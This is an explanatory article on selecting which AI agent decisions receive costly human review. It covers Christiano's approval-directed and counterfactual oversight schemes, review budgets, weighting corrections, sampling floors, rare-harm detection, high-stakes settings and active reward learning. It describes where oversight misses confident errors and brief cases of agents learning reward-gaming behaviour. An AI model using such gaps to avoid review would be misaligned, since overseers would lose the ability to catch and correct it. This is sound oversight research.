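# Choosing which AI decisions receive costly overseer review

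## What is being chosen, and why not review every decision?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people judge what the system does and correct it where they disagree. An AI agent, a program that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a long series of actions, can make thousands of decisions in the time a careful person needs to review one. Someone must therefore choose which decisions that person reviews.

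Suppose an AI agent makes 100,000 decisions a week for a company, such as editing files, answering customers and issuing refunds. One hundred of these decisions are harmful, and nobody knows in advance which. The overseer is the person, group or slower assisted process whose considered judgment counts as the standard. It can review only 1,000 decisions a week, so the other 99,000 go ahead without its judgment. If a review takes ten minutes, reviewing every decision would take more than 400 people working full time, while 1,000 reviews would take about four. The limit of 1,000 is the review budget, each full judgment by the overseer is a costly review, and the procedure that picks which decisions to review is the selection rule.

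Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around AI agents, excessive oversight reduces the efficiency gained by delegating and can also make the reviews worse. For more capable systems, the number of reviews becomes unmanageable. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes estimates that supervising the plans of a general AI would take billions or trillions of evaluations, since even one person on an ordinary day considers several plans per second.

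### Acting on a predicted judgment

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that, when nobody reviews a decision, the system act on its best guess at the overseer's verdict. His Arbital post *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and an overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest version to picture, Arthur uses a question-answering system to predict how good Hugh would call each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

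A goal-directed agent would search for whatever action best serves some objective. Arthur instead takes an action only if it looks good to him and he predicts that it would look good to Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In exchange, Hugh rarely has to rate an action himself, so he can oversee many agents at once. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had more time to deliberate than he really has, with assistants and hindsight if needed.

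Hugh's scoring method affects what Arthur does. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. Christiano would have Hugh penalize the risk itself and score a wrong crossing far below needless caution. Right-or-wrong scoring causes the same problem in the running case, where a predictor that always answers "approve" is right 99.9% of the time.

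Hugh can rate a choice without knowing how it will turn out. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a later post, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given what the AI knows. But if the ratings are used to train a model, someone has to produce some of them, which limits the overseer's deliberation to about a week. Christiano leaves open whether a week is enough to inform the overseer properly.

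The learned model that stands in for Hugh is an approval predictor, and it has to be trained on real verdicts. *Human in counterfactual loop*, another of Christiano's Arbital posts, describes a way to supply them. Each time the system needs feedback, it predicts what a human would say if consulted and uses that prediction in deciding what to do. It also selects a small fraction of decisions at random, 0.001% in his example, and sends each one with its context to a human, whose answer may arrive long after the event. At that rate, the agent in the running case would consult its overseer about once a week. The budget of 1,000 reviews corresponds to a rate of 1%, which is a thousand times higher.

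The question "What would the human have said?" concerns an event that did not happen, so the answer cannot be checked. If a coin flip determines whether the human reviews a decision, and the predictor cannot foresee the flip, it can instead predict what the human will say if the coin lands heads. That prediction can be checked on the occasions when it does. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano adds that the flip should come after the system has made its decision. Reviewed and unreviewed decisions then cannot differ in any way the learner could notice, so good behaviour on the reviewed ones is evidence about the rest.

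Christiano gives three reasons for consulting the overseer so rarely. First, human time is expensive, and one person can oversee many machines if each consultation is unlikely. Second, people are slow, and may take hours to give an answer that a machine needs in seconds. Third, an overseer with few cases can think for longer about each, which should reduce human error. But the probability should not fall to zero, because someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job, and because the predictor needs data. A sophisticated predictor might need little. From the remark "please be careful with those boxes", for example, it could predict objections to any plan that drops them. Christiano grants that a weak system may be able to make good predictions only if it consults the overseer regularly.

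Christiano concedes that the predictor can be wrong. If it is strong, any failure of the system comes from either a misprediction or a mistake the human would also have made, and he expects mispredictions to be rare in an AI that understands people very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), another early writer on AI alignment, replied that he did not expect most of the systems worth building to predict their operators reliably at the most critical moments. If he is right, a low average error rate offers little protection, because the few errors would occur where they do the most damage.

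### Three purposes of a review

A review can give the approval predictor a new example of the overseer's judgment to learn from, catch a bad decision before it takes effect, or help measure how often the system fails. Christiano's coin-flip method provides training examples and a measure of failures, but it doesn't by itself stop bad decisions, because the system acts on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads.

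These purposes call for different selection rules. For teaching, the 1,000 reviews should go to the decisions whose verdicts would most improve the predictor. For catching harmful decisions, they should go to the decisions most likely to do harm. For measuring, they should go to a sample that represents all 100,000 decisions.

American tax audits show how different the choices can be. Each year the Internal Revenue Service examines a random sample of returns, stratified by type of taxpayer, almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax owed and the tax paid) and to train the model that scores other returns for risk. Separate, narrower audits rely on those scores to collect money from people who under-report. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested different selection rules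 on audit data from 2006 to 2014. Each rule could select 600 audits a year from a pool of more than 10,000 returns, and had to yield an estimate of the average adjustment across the whole pool.

| Selection rule | Under-reported tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amount first ("greedy") | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% |
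| Random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% |

Greedy selection found more than three times as much money as random selection, but its estimates were consistently off. Henderson and colleagues devised adaptive bin sampling, which groups returns by predicted risk, draws more often from the risky groups, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It found nearly as much money as greedy selection and its estimates were right on average, but their spread was twice that of random selection, so a single estimate could be far off. A mixed rule can therefore serve both purposes, though with less precise estimates.

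Choosing cases for teaching distorts measurement in the same way. In active learning, a learner picks which examples people will label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that these examples do not come from the population distribution, so a plain average of the errors on them is a biased estimate. Suppose the 1,000 reviews go to suspicious-looking decisions and 60 turn out harmful. The failure rate among reviewed decisions is 6%, sixty times the true 0.1%. Weighting each result according to its chance of selection again corrects the bias. In the experiments in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), the bias appears when the estimator omits the weights.

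Overseers can know a model's failure rate accurately without knowing which prompts cause the failures. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B in two separate runs, collecting five answers to each prompt in the first and 150 in the second. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Some increase is expected when each prompt is asked more often, and the automated judge used for these counts agreed with a human on only 80% of a checked sample. Even so, five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate but missed about half of the dangerous prompts.

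When failures are rare, even estimating their rate takes many labelled cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the number needed for a fixed relative precision grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Two thousand trials of the models it studied typically produced no failures, which puts only an upper limit on the rate.

### Before the action or after it

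Only a review that comes before the action can stop it. This is usually done with an approval gate, where the agent pauses until a person says yes or no. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes the gate as the standard pattern for agents that run commands, edit files and deploy code, and argues that it poses a problem of allocation as well as classification, because every pause uses some of the limited human attention available. Each pause also delays the agent. A review after the action causes no delay, and the overseer can see how things turned out. It can be as useful for teaching and measurement as an earlier review, but by then any harm can only be repaired.

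Some mistakes are harder to repair than others. A company can reverse a mistaken refund but may be unable to restore a deleted archive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and reserves human review for actions that are irreversible, novel, high in impact, low in confidence or external in their effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that people need to assess agents' work while it is under way, because errors can be costly or irreversible and checking finished outputs misses some of them.

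Christiano's scheme also allows review in advance. He writes in *Approval directed agents* that in high-stakes settings, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh before acting, even when Arthur correctly predicts the answer. An agent that asks only when it is unsure will not ask when it is confident but wrong.

### Terms for uncertainty and error

The main worry about any selection rule that relies on the model's own uncertainty is that the model can be confident and wrong. Judging such a rule requires a few terms from statistics and machine learning.

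Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or disagreement in the answers, and more data would not reduce it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of training lets a model predict heads with better than 50% confidence. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. A model trained mostly on English has high epistemic uncertainty in a language with little written material, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that training on more languages would reduce it. When reviews are used to teach a model, this distinction determines whether a review is worth requesting. If two careful overseers would disagree about a refund, another verdict on similar refunds may teach the model little.

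The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. When a straight-line model is fitted to data that do not follow a line, some error remains however much data it gets. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) observes that whether this error counts as aleatoric depends on whether one holds the type of model fixed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes a sharper objection, using an example with two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, every label equals a single hidden bit, about which region 0 carries no information. A million more labels from region 0 would leave the uncertainty about region 1 at one bit, while a single label from region 1 would remove it. More data therefore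 reduce epistemic uncertainty only if they carry information about what is unknown. For an overseer with 1,000 reviews, where the reviews are spent matters as much as how many there are.

Calibration and discrimination describe how good a confidence score is. A model is calibrated if about a fraction *p* of the answers it gives confidence *p* are right. Its score discriminates if right answers tend to receive higher confidence than wrong ones. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

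A confidence score can be well calibrated but unable to rank decisions by risk, or the reverse. If the agent in the running case gave every decision a confidence of 99.9%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the score would be useless for choosing which 1,000 to review. If it gave 60% to every sound decision and 50% to every harmful one, it would be very poorly calibrated, but the selection rule could find all 100 harmful decisions. Real models can show a milder form of this mismatch. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), a test on medical questions, one model reached an AUROC of 0.811 although its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

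A confident error is a wrong decision to which the model gives high confidence. Even a well-calibrated model can make such errors. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that one model made 6 errors in 819 answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more. Four of these errors were among the 728 answers with a stated confidence of 1.00, a rate that a well-calibrated model could produce, allowing for rounding. The score did not distinguish those four errors from the 724 correct answers.

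Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or calibrated on and the cases it now meets. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) simulates one by switching a question-answering model to harder prompts partway through, after which its accuracy falls. In a simpler example from Yudkowsky, a human can see inside ten barrels but an AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, but it holds white balls, so the mistake is obvious to the human. A selection rule that sent only low-confidence predictions to the overseer would probably not have sent the tenth barrel for review.

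## What can random review achieve on its own?

The simplest selection rule gives every decision the same small chance of review. It uses no risk score, so errors in a score cannot affect which decisions are reviewed, and it is a hard baseline to beat in experiments. It can be combined with an approval predictor to supply a training signal that equals the overseer's judgment on average, but it stops very little harm.

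### Correcting a cheap prediction

Suppose training makes the agent more likely to repeat decisions that earned a high reward. Ideally the reward for each decision would be A, the overseer's rating from 0 to 1. The approval predictor's estimate, A′, takes almost no effort to produce, but an agent rewarded with A′ alone would learn to do whatever the predictor overrates.

Christiano proposes giving the agent a reward of A′ for every decision and having the overseer review a random share ε of them. For each reviewed decision, the agent receives an additional reward of (A − A′)/ε. Dividing by ε compensates for the decisions that nobody reviewed. At a review rate of 1%, each reviewed decision represents 100 decisions, so its correction is multiplied by 100.

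Take a decision that the predictor rates at 0.9 and the overseer would rate at 0.4. With probability 99% nobody reviews it, and it earns 0.9. With probability 1% the overseer reviews it, the correction is −0.5/0.01 = −50, and it earns −49.1. The average is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × (−49.1) = 0.4, exactly the overseer's rating. In general, the expected reward is

A′ + ε × (A − A′)/ε = A.

The reward is therefore an unbiased estimate of the overseer's judgment, however bad the predictor is. Even if the predictor gave 0.9 to everything, the reward would still match the overseer's judgment on average.

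A bad predictor makes the reward noisy instead. The correction equals (A − A′)/ε with probability ε and zero otherwise, so its average square is (A − A′)²/ε. Subtracting the square of its mean, (A − A′)², gives the variance that random review adds:

(1 − ε)/ε × (A − A′)².

In the example, the variance is 99 × 0.25, or about 25, so the standard deviation is about 5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent would need very many similar decisions before the noise averaged out. With a prediction error of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the variance would be a hundred times smaller.

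Christiano suggests setting the review probability ε to about σ, the predictor's root-mean-square error (the square root of its average squared error). With ε = σ, a typical correction is σ/σ = 1, the full width of the rating scale. The average added variance is (1 − σ)/σ × σ² = σ(1 − σ), which never exceeds a quarter. A predictor with σ = 0.05 would need 5% of decisions reviewed, and halving its error would halve the number of reviews. This setting is a rule of thumb, since a lower ε makes the reward noisier but leaves it unbiased.

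A small average error can include a few very large ones. A σ of 0.05 could mean that every prediction is off by 0.05, or that 399 predictions in 400 are perfect and the other is off by a full point. In the second case, reviewing 5% of decisions produces no correction for long stretches and then one of 20 points.

Christiano's simplest version uses some reward R that is already available, such as the money the agent earns, instead of a model of the overseer, and adds (A − R)/ε in the reviewed cases. A trained predictor can use R as one of its inputs and come closer to A. He argues that the difficulty of training this predictor depends on how hard it is to learn what the overseer approves of, not on how hard the agent's task is.

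### Letting the chance of review vary

The formula still works if some decisions have a higher chance of review than others. Let π(x) be the chance of review for a decision with features x, such as the size of a refund or the type of file. When the overseer reviews the decision, the correction is (A − A′)/π(x). Its expected value is still A − A′, because the chance of review cancels. Statisticians call this division inverse-probability weighting. A reviewed decision counts as 20 decisions if its chance of review was 1 in 20, and as 200 if its chance was 1 in 200.

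Several fields developed the formula separately. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, trace it to work on survey sampling from 1976, causal inference from 1994 and machine learning from 2023. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use it with a predictive model to decide which labels to collect. They assume nothing about how good the model is, but they require the prediction and the chance of review to depend only on earlier information. If the predictor had already trained on the verdict meant to correct it, A − A′ would be too small.

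Every kind of decision the predictor might get wrong also needs a nonzero chance of review. Without one, reviewers can't correct the predictor's errors on that kind of decision, and those errors stay in the estimate.

Any positive π(x) gives the right answer on average, but some choices give a much less noisy one. For the average rating of *n* decisions, Zrnic and Candès show that the variance is

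(1/*n*) × (Var(A) + E[(A − A′)² × (1/π(x) − 1)]),

where E stands for the average over cases. Only the last term depends on who gets reviewed. A slightly higher chance of review for one kind of case reduces its contribution by an amount proportional to (error/π)². If the ratio of error to π were higher for refunds than for file edits, moving a few reviews from edits to refunds would lower the total. The variance is therefore least when the ratio is the same everywhere, which means that π(x) should be proportional to the expected size of the error. (Strictly, this is the root-mean-square error among cases with the same features.) A case with ten times the expected error should have ten times the chance of review.

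Zrnic and Candès call this the "oracle" rule because it depends on errors that nobody knows before the reviews, so they approximate it. When the model predicts a number, they train a second model on past cases to predict the size of the first model's errors. When the answer is yes or no, they take the probability *p* that the model gives to "yes" and use 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) as the uncertainty. This is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1.

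One test of the method used a Pew Research Center survey about political messaging after the 2020 US election. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging, targeted sampling needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample, and about 25% fewer than a random sample used to correct a model's predictions. If the plain sample needed 1,000 answers, the random sample with predictions would need roughly 200 and the targeted one 150. Most of the reduction therefore came from the predictions and the correction, both of which work with uniform random review. Targeting mattered more for estimating how income varies with age in census data, where a plain sample of 1,000 would correspond to about 500 answers for random sampling with corrected predictions and 200 for targeted sampling.

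### The sampling floor

Targeting can also make the estimate worse. Suppose the predictor is off by 0.05 on 90% of decisions (the easy cases) and by 0.5 on the other 10% (the hard cases), and the overseer can review 5% of decisions. The table gives the variance that each rule adds per decision. Its last column gives the rate of uniform random review that would produce the same variance.

| Rule | Chance of review, easy cases | Chance of review, hard cases | Added variance | Equivalent uniform rate |
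|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.52 | 5% |
| Ideal targeting | 2.6% | 26.3% | 0.15 | 15% |
| Targeting with the scores swapped | 5.5% | 0.5% | 4.6 | 0.6% |
| Half uniform, half ideal | 3.8% | 15.7% | 0.19 | 12% |
| Half uniform, half swapped | 5.2% | 2.8% | 0.92 | 2.9% |

Ideal targeting makes each review worth about three uniform ones. If the model is instead most confident where it is most often wrong, the same 5% budget is worth less than a uniform rate of 1%. Nearly all of the variance in this second case comes from the hard cases. Each has about a 1 in 180 chance of review, so an error of 0.5 produces a correction of about 90 points when the overseer reviews one.

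Spending half the budget uniformly gives every decision at least a 2.5% chance of review, whatever its score. This minimum, called a sampling floor, raises the variance only from 0.15 to 0.19 when the scores are good, and it cuts the damage from swapped scores by four fifths. If a share τ of the budget is spent uniformly, the variance can never exceed that of uniform review with that share alone, however bad the scores are. With half the budget spent uniformly, the worst case is the variance of uniform review at a rate of 2.5%.

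Zrnic and Candès recommend such a mixture because a model's reported uncertainty can be almost zero on a case it gets badly wrong. They choose τ from past data when they have it, and set it to one half when the model keeps learning as labels arrive. Targeting needed this protection when they trained the survey model on only ten answers, because it could then do worse than uniform sampling. When they retrained the model after every 100 new answers, targeting saved about 30% of the budget compared with uniform sampling.

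A fixed mixture can still do worse than uniform review, as the last row of the table shows. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) therefore tune the mixture to the quality of the scores. They use part of the budget to label an initial batch, estimate from it where the model's errors are large, and choose the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. Because those error estimates may be wrong, they assume the least favourable errors in them, up to a set size. The tuned rule stayed near uniform when the initial batch was small and moved towards targeting as the batch grew.

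In one test, Li and colleagues used the confidence that the language model GPT-4o stated in its own answers when labelling the political leaning of news articles, the politeness of online requests and misinformation in headlines. Sampling in proportion to the model's stated doubt often gave very wide margins of error, because an overconfident answer had a tiny chance of review and therefore a huge weight when someone checked it. The tuned mixture was essentially never worse than uniform or targeted sampling. However, the theoretical guarantee applies only to large samples, and they acknowledge that the result is sensitive to how much estimation error they allow for.

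The preferred way of mixing targeted and uniform review also does not guarantee every decision a minimum chance of review. It multiplies powers of the two chances instead of adding shares of them, so if the targeted chance is zero, the combined chance is zero too. This means a decision with a stated confidence of exactly 100% would never reach the overseer unless the designers set a minimum separately. The model in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* was sometimes wrong when its stated confidence was exactly 100%.

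Independent coin flips also make the number of reviews unpredictable. With 100,000 decisions a week and a 1% chance of review for each, the overseer would average 1,000 reviews a week, but the number would vary between about 940 and 1,060 in most weeks. Skalnes and Oberst propose a method that adjusts the coins' probabilities, then repeats the whole draw until it contains exactly the intended number of reviews. The adjustment ensures that every decision keeps its intended chance of review. In large populations, the resulting estimate is never noisier than with independent flips, and it can be much less noisy when the predictor is systematically wrong. The method needs the complete list of decisions before the draw, so it suits a weekly review of past actions better than an approval gate.

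### Rare harms

At a review rate of 1%, the overseer in the running case will see an average of one of the 100 harmful decisions each week. It will see none in 37% of weeks (0.99¹⁰⁰). Catching half of the harmful decisions at random would take 50,000 reviews a week. Apart from any deterrent effect, random review barely reduces the harm.

The training signal is also noisy. If the predictor approves everything, each harmful decision earns a reward of 1, with a correction of −100 if the overseer reviews it. The average across all harmful decisions is 0, as it should be, but the agent receives one large penalty in a typical week and none in many others. The estimated failure rate is equally noisy, with a correct average of 0.1% but a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

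A week with no failures in the sample is weak evidence of safety. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random reviews find no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean reviews, the overseer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would allow 300 harmful decisions a week. At the actual rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 is clean 37% of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean reviews, or nearly 58 years at 1,000 a week.

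Even a crude risk score can greatly increase the number of harmful decisions caught. Suppose an automated check flags 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions as suspicious, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If the overseer uses all 1,000 reviews on flagged decisions, it catches about 45 harmful ones, compared with about one under random review. However, it will estimate the total number of harmful decisions at close to 90, and reviewing more flagged decisions would not reveal the other ten.

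If half the budget goes to a sampling floor instead, every decision has at least a 0.5% chance of review, and each flagged decision has a 25.5% chance. The overseer then catches about 23 harmful decisions. Its estimate of the total number of harmful decisions is right on average, with a standard error of about 47, compared with about 100 under uniform review. Almost nine tenths of the remaining variance comes from the ten harmful decisions that the check failed to flag. The floor will probably catch none of those ten in a given week, since it catches one every 20 weeks on average, but it means that such decisions will eventually show up in the estimate.

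### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

How much the missed decisions matter depends on whether anyone can correct the system in time. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a low-stakes situation as one where "we care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behaviour matters, measured over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly because its inputs have changed, retraining it on recent decisions labelled by the overseer corrects the fault, and the losses in the meantime are small.

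Christiano makes this precise for a sequence of T decisions. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. He wants the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as it should, to grow no faster than ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, the permitted total loss is ten times larger, so the permitted loss per decision falls to a tenth. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

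The company in the running case can change both numbers. If the agent only issues refunds of up to $100 and the company retrains it weekly, ρk is $10 million, the cost of a week in which every decision goes wrong. Daily retraining would reduce this to about $1.4 million, and a refund limit of $10 would divide either figure by ten. If the agent can also delete the only copy of the company's archive, one decision can cost more than the company can afford, and faster retraining does not help.

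In a low-stakes setting, an unbiased training signal is nearly enough to keep the total loss within the bound. Christiano argues that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, should achieve this if the signal estimates the value of each decision correctly on average. The correction formula produces such a signal from random reviews if the overseer's ratings reflect the real value of the decisions. The proof covers only convex problems, in which gradual improvement cannot get stuck at a poor solution, and neural networks do not meet that condition. Christiano expects them to behave similarly because a good alignment method must in any case make the well-behaved model about as easy to find as the badly behaved one.

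The proviso about the overseer's ratings is serious because random review corrects the predictor's errors but not the overseer's. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Ziegler describes the difficulty of oversight as one of two parts of the alignment problem, a division he credits to Christiano. People want powerful AI to do things they cannot do and may not understand, so they may be unable to tell whether an action was good. Christiano accepts that low stakes do not rule out disaster, because even if every large change has to happen in thousands of small steps, the situation can deteriorate badly when people cannot understand any of the steps.

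A setting is high-stakes if a single decision can do irreversible or unacceptable damage. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Random review of real decisions is of little use in these settings because it can't provide an example of a catastrophe to learn from until one has happened.

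If the dangerous decisions belong to a recognisable group, the overseer can review all of them in advance. Suppose only 300 of the agent's weekly decisions can destroy data. Reviewing all 300 leaves 700 of the 1,000 reviews for the rest. The correction formula still applies, and the 300 add no variance because their chance of review is 100%. But the overseer must know which decisions are dangerous, and there must be time to wait for an answer.

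Christiano's model of catastrophes assumes that the overseer can judge any situation during training, including invented ones, but that the agent cannot consult it while acting. With unlimited reviews, one could search through every possible situation, have the overseer judge what the agent does in each, and train the agent against every catastrophe found. That search would take far too long, so he suggests approximating it with an adversary, another model that learns to invent situations in which the agent fails. Each failure becomes a training example with a reward of −1, and the agent is deployed only after the adversary has failed to find such a situation a set number of times in a row.

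This approach uses the review budget on situations chosen to be dangerous, most of which might never come up in a random sample. Finding no failures is still limited evidence. If the adversary fails 1,000 times, the rule of three shows only that this particular adversary succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time, and a real situation may be one it would never have invented. Christiano himself thinks adversarial training has serious problems and cannot work alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a way to avoid sampling altogether by estimating properties of a model's behaviour, such as its expected loss, directly from the network's weights.

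## Which decisions does active reward learning send for review?

Active reward learning selects the decisions whose verdicts should most improve the approval predictor. Researchers call this predictor a reward model because its output serves as the agent's reward during training. In games and simulated robotics, the approach has often reduced the number of verdicts needed to train the predictor. Results with large language models are mixed, and choosing decisions at random has sometimes worked just as well.

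### The loop

An early version comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them access to the score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The system repeats four steps:

1. Train the reward model on the comparisons collected so far.
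2. Train the agent to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and record what it does.
3. Draw many pairs of clips from the recordings and score each pair by how much an answer would teach the reward model.
4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to a person, add the answers to the data and return to step 1.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and these add up to a total, R. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip to the second is

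e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a three-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious.

Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. After 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game.

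Overseers have to keep answering questions throughout training. When all their comparisons came from the beginning, the reward model learned only from early behaviour and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies.

### Measuring how much an answer would teach

For the third step, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble, or group, of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. The models' predictions should be similar where the data determine the answer, so the variance of the predictions is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

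Expected information gain is a more exact score. It treats each member of the ensemble as a hypothesis about the overseer and measures, in bits, how much an answer would reveal about which member is right:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction).

Here H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that has probability *p* of being "yes". It is 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.47 bits when *p* is 90% or 10%, and zero when the answer is certain. The first term is the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew which member was right, and no answer can remove it.

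| Predicted chance that the overseer approves | Average | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members say 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half say 90%, half say 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Half say 70%, half say 30% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.12 bits |
| Half say 100%, half say 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.24 bits |

If every ensemble member predicts a 50% chance of approval, the overseer's answer fits all of them equally well and gives no evidence about which is right. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, an approval raises the probability that the first half is right from 50% to 90%. In both cases the average prediction is 50% and total uncertainty is 1 bit, so a rule that considers only the average would give them the same priority.

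Variance distinguishes those two cases but misses other differences. The split between 100% and 60% has the same variance as the split between 70% and 30% but gives twice as much information, because a single refusal would rule out every member that predicted 100%.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses information gain to choose questions for a robot arm. The hypotheses are different weightings of features such as distance to a person or a hot stove. The best question is a pair of movements on which plausible weightings predict opposite answers.

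### Learning only what affects the agent's choices

A reward model can become more accurate without improving the agent's decisions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can make only four moves on a small grid with walls, and the person's ratings of the cherry, pear, apple and corn are unknown. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them depends on the ratings of the apple and the corn. Asking about those two foods is enough to choose a route, while learning an accurate reward model would require asking about all four.

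Information Directed Reward Learning applies the same reasoning to larger problems. The method keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, draws several at random and works out the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each. It finds the two of these policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then chooses the question whose answer should reveal the most about that difference.

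The total reward of a policy is the sum, over all states, of how often the policy visits the state times the reward there. The difference between policies 1 and 2 is therefore

Σ (f₁(s) − f₂(s)) × r(s),

where f₁(s) and f₂(s) are the visit frequencies and r(s) is the reward in state s. Both of the robot's routes visit the cherry equally often, so its factor is zero and its value makes no difference, however uncertain it is. The method also avoids spending questions on two policies that would earn almost the same. In simulated driving and movement tasks, Lindner and colleagues report similar or better performance than earlier methods, with significantly fewer questions.

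*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that chooses an action at every step and decides whether to see the reward. Its objective is the total reward, seen or unseen, minus a fixed amount, *c*, for each reward it chooses to see. An ideal agent chooses to see a reward only if the expected improvement in its later decisions is worth more than *c*.

Suppose a review costs the company in the running case $20. The reviewer's answer has a 2% chance of changing how the agent handles a common type of refund, and the change would save $1 on each later refund of that type. If 5,000 such refunds are still to come, the answer is worth 0.02 × $1 × 5,000 = $100, so the agent should ask. If only 500 are, the answer is worth $10, which is less than the review costs, so the agent should not ask.

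In the simplest version, where the agent keeps choosing among the same few options, the best strategy is to ask about rewards for a while and then stop for good. Once the agent stops asking, it gets no new information, so the value of asking can only fall as time runs out. The agent should also never ask about the reward of a state that every policy visits, such as the opening position in chess.

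The value of an answer is hard to calculate. One more answer rarely changes which option looks best, although several together might, so a learner that values each question in isolation will stop asking too soon, as Krueger and colleagues point out. Christiano and colleagues thought questions would ideally be scored by the expected value of the information, and called the ensemble variance they used instead "a crude approximation".

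### Does it beat random choice?

Christiano and colleagues compared their ensemble rule with random selection and found that in some tasks the rule "actually impairs performance". Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, count improvements in about three quarters of the tasks in the same experiments. The comparisons used simulated answers and averaged only three to five training runs per task, so small differences may be noise.

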